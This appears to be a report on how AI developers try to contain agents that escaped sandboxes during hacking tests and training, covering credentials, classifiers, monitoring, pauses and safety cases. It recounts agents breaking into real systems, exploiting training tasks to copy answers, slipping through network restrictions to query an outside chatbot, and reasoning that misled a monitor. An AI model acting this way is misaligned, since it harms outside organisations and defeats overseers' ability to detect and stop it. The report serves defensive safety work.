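Agents often need passwords or digital keys for their work. If a key expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file the following week can't use it. Limiting what the key allows also helps, since an agent that can only read one folder can't delete a database.

Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also asks external testers to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar cuts to permanent privileges in the company's research environment.

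A company can limit only the credentials it controls. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face with credentials that the platform's users had accidentally exposed. Short-lived credentials also offer little protection if an agent takes over the service that issues them, because the agent can keep creating new ones.

### Refusals and classifiers

Released models have two further safeguards: refusal training, and classifiers that filter their inputs and outputs.

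Anthropic later tested whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in the company's programming agent would have blocked two. This is encouraging, but the company tested its own safeguards on only three cases, which it already knew about. Classifiers also have trouble when an attack looks like legitimate security work, which is how the GTG-1002 hackers presented theirs.

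Refusal training seems less dependable. When Anthropic simulated the kind of test that went wrong, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30%, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in a real environment could be lower.

The best sign of restraint in the July incidents was a research model that stopped attacking when it identified its target as real, but it may have stopped by chance. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

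Training can encourage break-ins. Axios reports that in one OpenAI training run, agents increasingly exploited parts of their environment when their tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program but exploited a weakness to reach the original and copied the answer.

Anthropic had been trying to remove such tasks before the summer. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them, including rewards for cheating. It fixed those tasks before using them again. Other faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms.

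### Monitoring, stopping and logs

A monitor can check an agent's commands, network traffic and written reasoning. It is most useful if it can stop the agent before a harmful command runs. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to do this. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier should block the action, end the task and alert a person.

In OpenAI's monitoring system, detectors that need little computing power examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an agent that ran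 one command every five seconds could run 720 commands in that hour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

Automatic blocking is faster, but false alarms are a problem because real break-ins are rare. Anthropic's first audit found six break-ins in 141,006 test runs. A monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of runs would have ended about 1,400 legitimate tests to catch those six.

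Some behaviour is hard to recognise from single commands. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. Such monitoring may be necessary for long runs like those in the Anthropic incidents, which each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

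An agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts after a run ends, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Monitors should therefore also check network records, which show whether an agent reached a real server regardless of what the model believed.

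A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving during training may learn to evade detection instead of behaving better. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid encouraging this.

Complete logs let investigators reconstruct an attack and find others, though they don't stop one. They should be stored where the agent can't change them, and somebody has to search all of them. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts of a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company found them in August, and only because it was gathering material for an outside review by METR.

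Staff also have to act on what monitors find. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

### Why hacking tests are the hardest case

A test of hacking ability removes several safeguards at once. Testers switch off the classifiers to see what the model can do without them. The model may not have finished its safety training either, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The task also rewards breaking in, so persistence and unusual methods earn a higher score.

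Suppose three independent safeguards each fail once in 20 attempts. All three would fail together once in 8,000 attempts. If testers switched off two of them, the remaining one would still fail once in 20. Developers run these tests many thousands of times, so relying on one safeguard would lead to hundreds of failures instead of a few.

The July escape at OpenAI relied on a previously unknown software flaw, whereas the contractor Irregular had wrongly left test machines connected to the internet. An agent needs no skill to exploit an open connection, but a company may find it harder to prevent one when a contractor runs the machines. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year. It later said it had overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by third parties.

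Tests run only on closed networks may underestimate what a model could do outside them. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access so that they could find their own tools and work more like real attackers. For tests that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its permitted targets.

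Anthropic has also asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to several practices:

- Before testing begins, a model should try to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers should confirm that each task has a solution, since agents stuck on an impossible task often look for another way to complete it.
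- The prompt should state which targets and actions are allowed, and give its limits as instructions, not as claims about the environment.
- A monitor that knows these limits should watch continuously, alert a person and end the test if the agent crosses them.

If an agent is told that there is no internet and then finds a real website, it can conclude that the website must be simulated. An instruction not to use the internet doesn't give the agent a reason to conclude this, because the instruction still makes sense if the internet is there. But instructions aren't enough on their own, because OpenAI's agents ignored theirs in July.

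### What the companies paused

Both companies stopped some of their work after the breaches. Several pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. The table combines the companies' statements with press reports.

| Company | Pause | Work affected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the July breach | Research runs of advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Restarted case by case under new controls |
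| Anthropic | From 23 July | Cyber evaluations | Internal and external tests had restarted by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Most had restarted by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Its largest planned run stayed on hold at the time |
| OpenAI | September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Restarted on 1 October |

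OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Before the breach, it mainly monitored internal use of its advanced models and their main training runs, and did not cover every test or training run that involved tools. By November, it was monitoring all internal uses of its advanced models that involved tools.

These pauses delayed the companies' work, which is some evidence that they took the problem seriously. But the companies decided for themselves when it was safe to restart.

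### The escape of 20 September

About a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, another agent got around them, this time during a training run rather than a hacking test. The agent had to identify someone from clues in a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from a public test and looked for the answer in the test's files. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent then exploited a gap in the network restrictions to send questions to an outside chatbot.

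The known harm was slight. After checking that the connection worked, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task. In the other four, the agent asked for ways to reach more of the web, so it might have gone further.

An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to. They stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is five times the limit OpenAI's August rule set for resolving its most serious alerts, though it is unclear whether this alert was one of them.

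OpenAI says its training already penalised this behaviour, so the penalty alone wasn't enough to prevent it. The company abandoned that model's training and added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the escape. It counts its 11-day pause from the incident, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. But it first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider pause later, so some other work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

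The incident also revealed a weakness in OpenAI's safety case for the run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's safety case relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second was closer to correct, detection was of limited use while the agent kept running.

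Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", a goal the company had not yet reached. Writing down the assumptions helps staff test each one beforehand and see afterwards which one failed. OpenAI has since expanded its safety cases to cover large-scale attacks by its own agents. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions to proceed, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither body is independent of OpenAI.

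### How much outsiders have checked

Outsiders have checked the companies' accounts of the breaches more than the fixes they made afterward. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike to validate its understanding of the Hugging Face breach, but that validation isn't evidence that the controls OpenAI added later work.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal safeguards. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this by late October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

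OpenAI used its agents to test its new restrictions before training resumed. The company said the agents found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing" their activity from monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use or easy to detect. The test was still valuable because it found real flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. But a more capable model may find a route that these agents missed.

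Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR gets broad access to transcripts, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Because the investigation concerns the incidents, a favourable result would not by itself confirm that Anthropic's new safeguards work.

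Incidents have also continued elsewhere, including at Epoch AI and WorkOS in October. No later escape from OpenAI's training environment appears to have become public by late November, but this is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic took seven months to find one of its own incidents.

### What lets victims notice

OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face's staff and AI tools detected and stopped the July attack, and began reconstructing what had happened, before OpenAI's teams contacted Hugging Face. The attack was noisy, which probably made it easier to detect.

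Package registries have a different advantage, since every upload passes through them. PyPI's automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but only after 15 systems had run it. At RubyGems, the volume of packages revealed the flood in May.

Victims are more likely to miss quiet intrusions. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by its July disclosure had noticed anything. Victims can't rely on the developer to notice first either. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but a notice sent after a long review may come too late to prevent the damage.

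Potential targets can do a lot to protect themselves with ordinary security measures. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* passes on experts' advice to require strong authentication, accept connections only from approved addresses where possible, limit outgoing traffic and treat outsiders' code as untrusted. Some of these measures would have helped against Claude, which exploited weak passwords. Claude also got into a security company whose scanner apparently treated packages from PyPI as safe to install.

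Test operators could shorten the time it takes to identify an agent by contacting likely targets in advance. Before a large test, an operator could give package registries, code platforms and the hosts of test answers an emergency contact, the test dates and the network addresses its agents might use. In July, OpenAI traced the intruders to its own agents a week after Hugging Face had cut them off. With a contact and a list of addresses, the two companies might have identified the agents much earlier and stopped any related activity sooner.

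Hugging Face was a fairly predictable target, because OpenAI's agents inferred that it might host the answers to their test. Other targets are much harder to predict. One of Anthropic's models attacked a company because it had the same name as a fictional company, and another scanned about 9,000 targets. Operators can't warn every possible target, so they also need a public contact that staff answer at any hour.

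Advance warning has risks, since a target might dismiss a criminal's attack as a test, or a criminal might claim to be running one. An agent that takes over someone else's server will also appear under an unlisted address. Targets should therefore block unexpected activity first, then ask the contact where it came from.

Arnold and Llerena add that governments should be able to pass information from incident reports to vulnerable companies, since a flaw in one piece of software can affect many organisations. The information could reach targets that no operator thought to warn, but only after someone has discovered and reported an incident.
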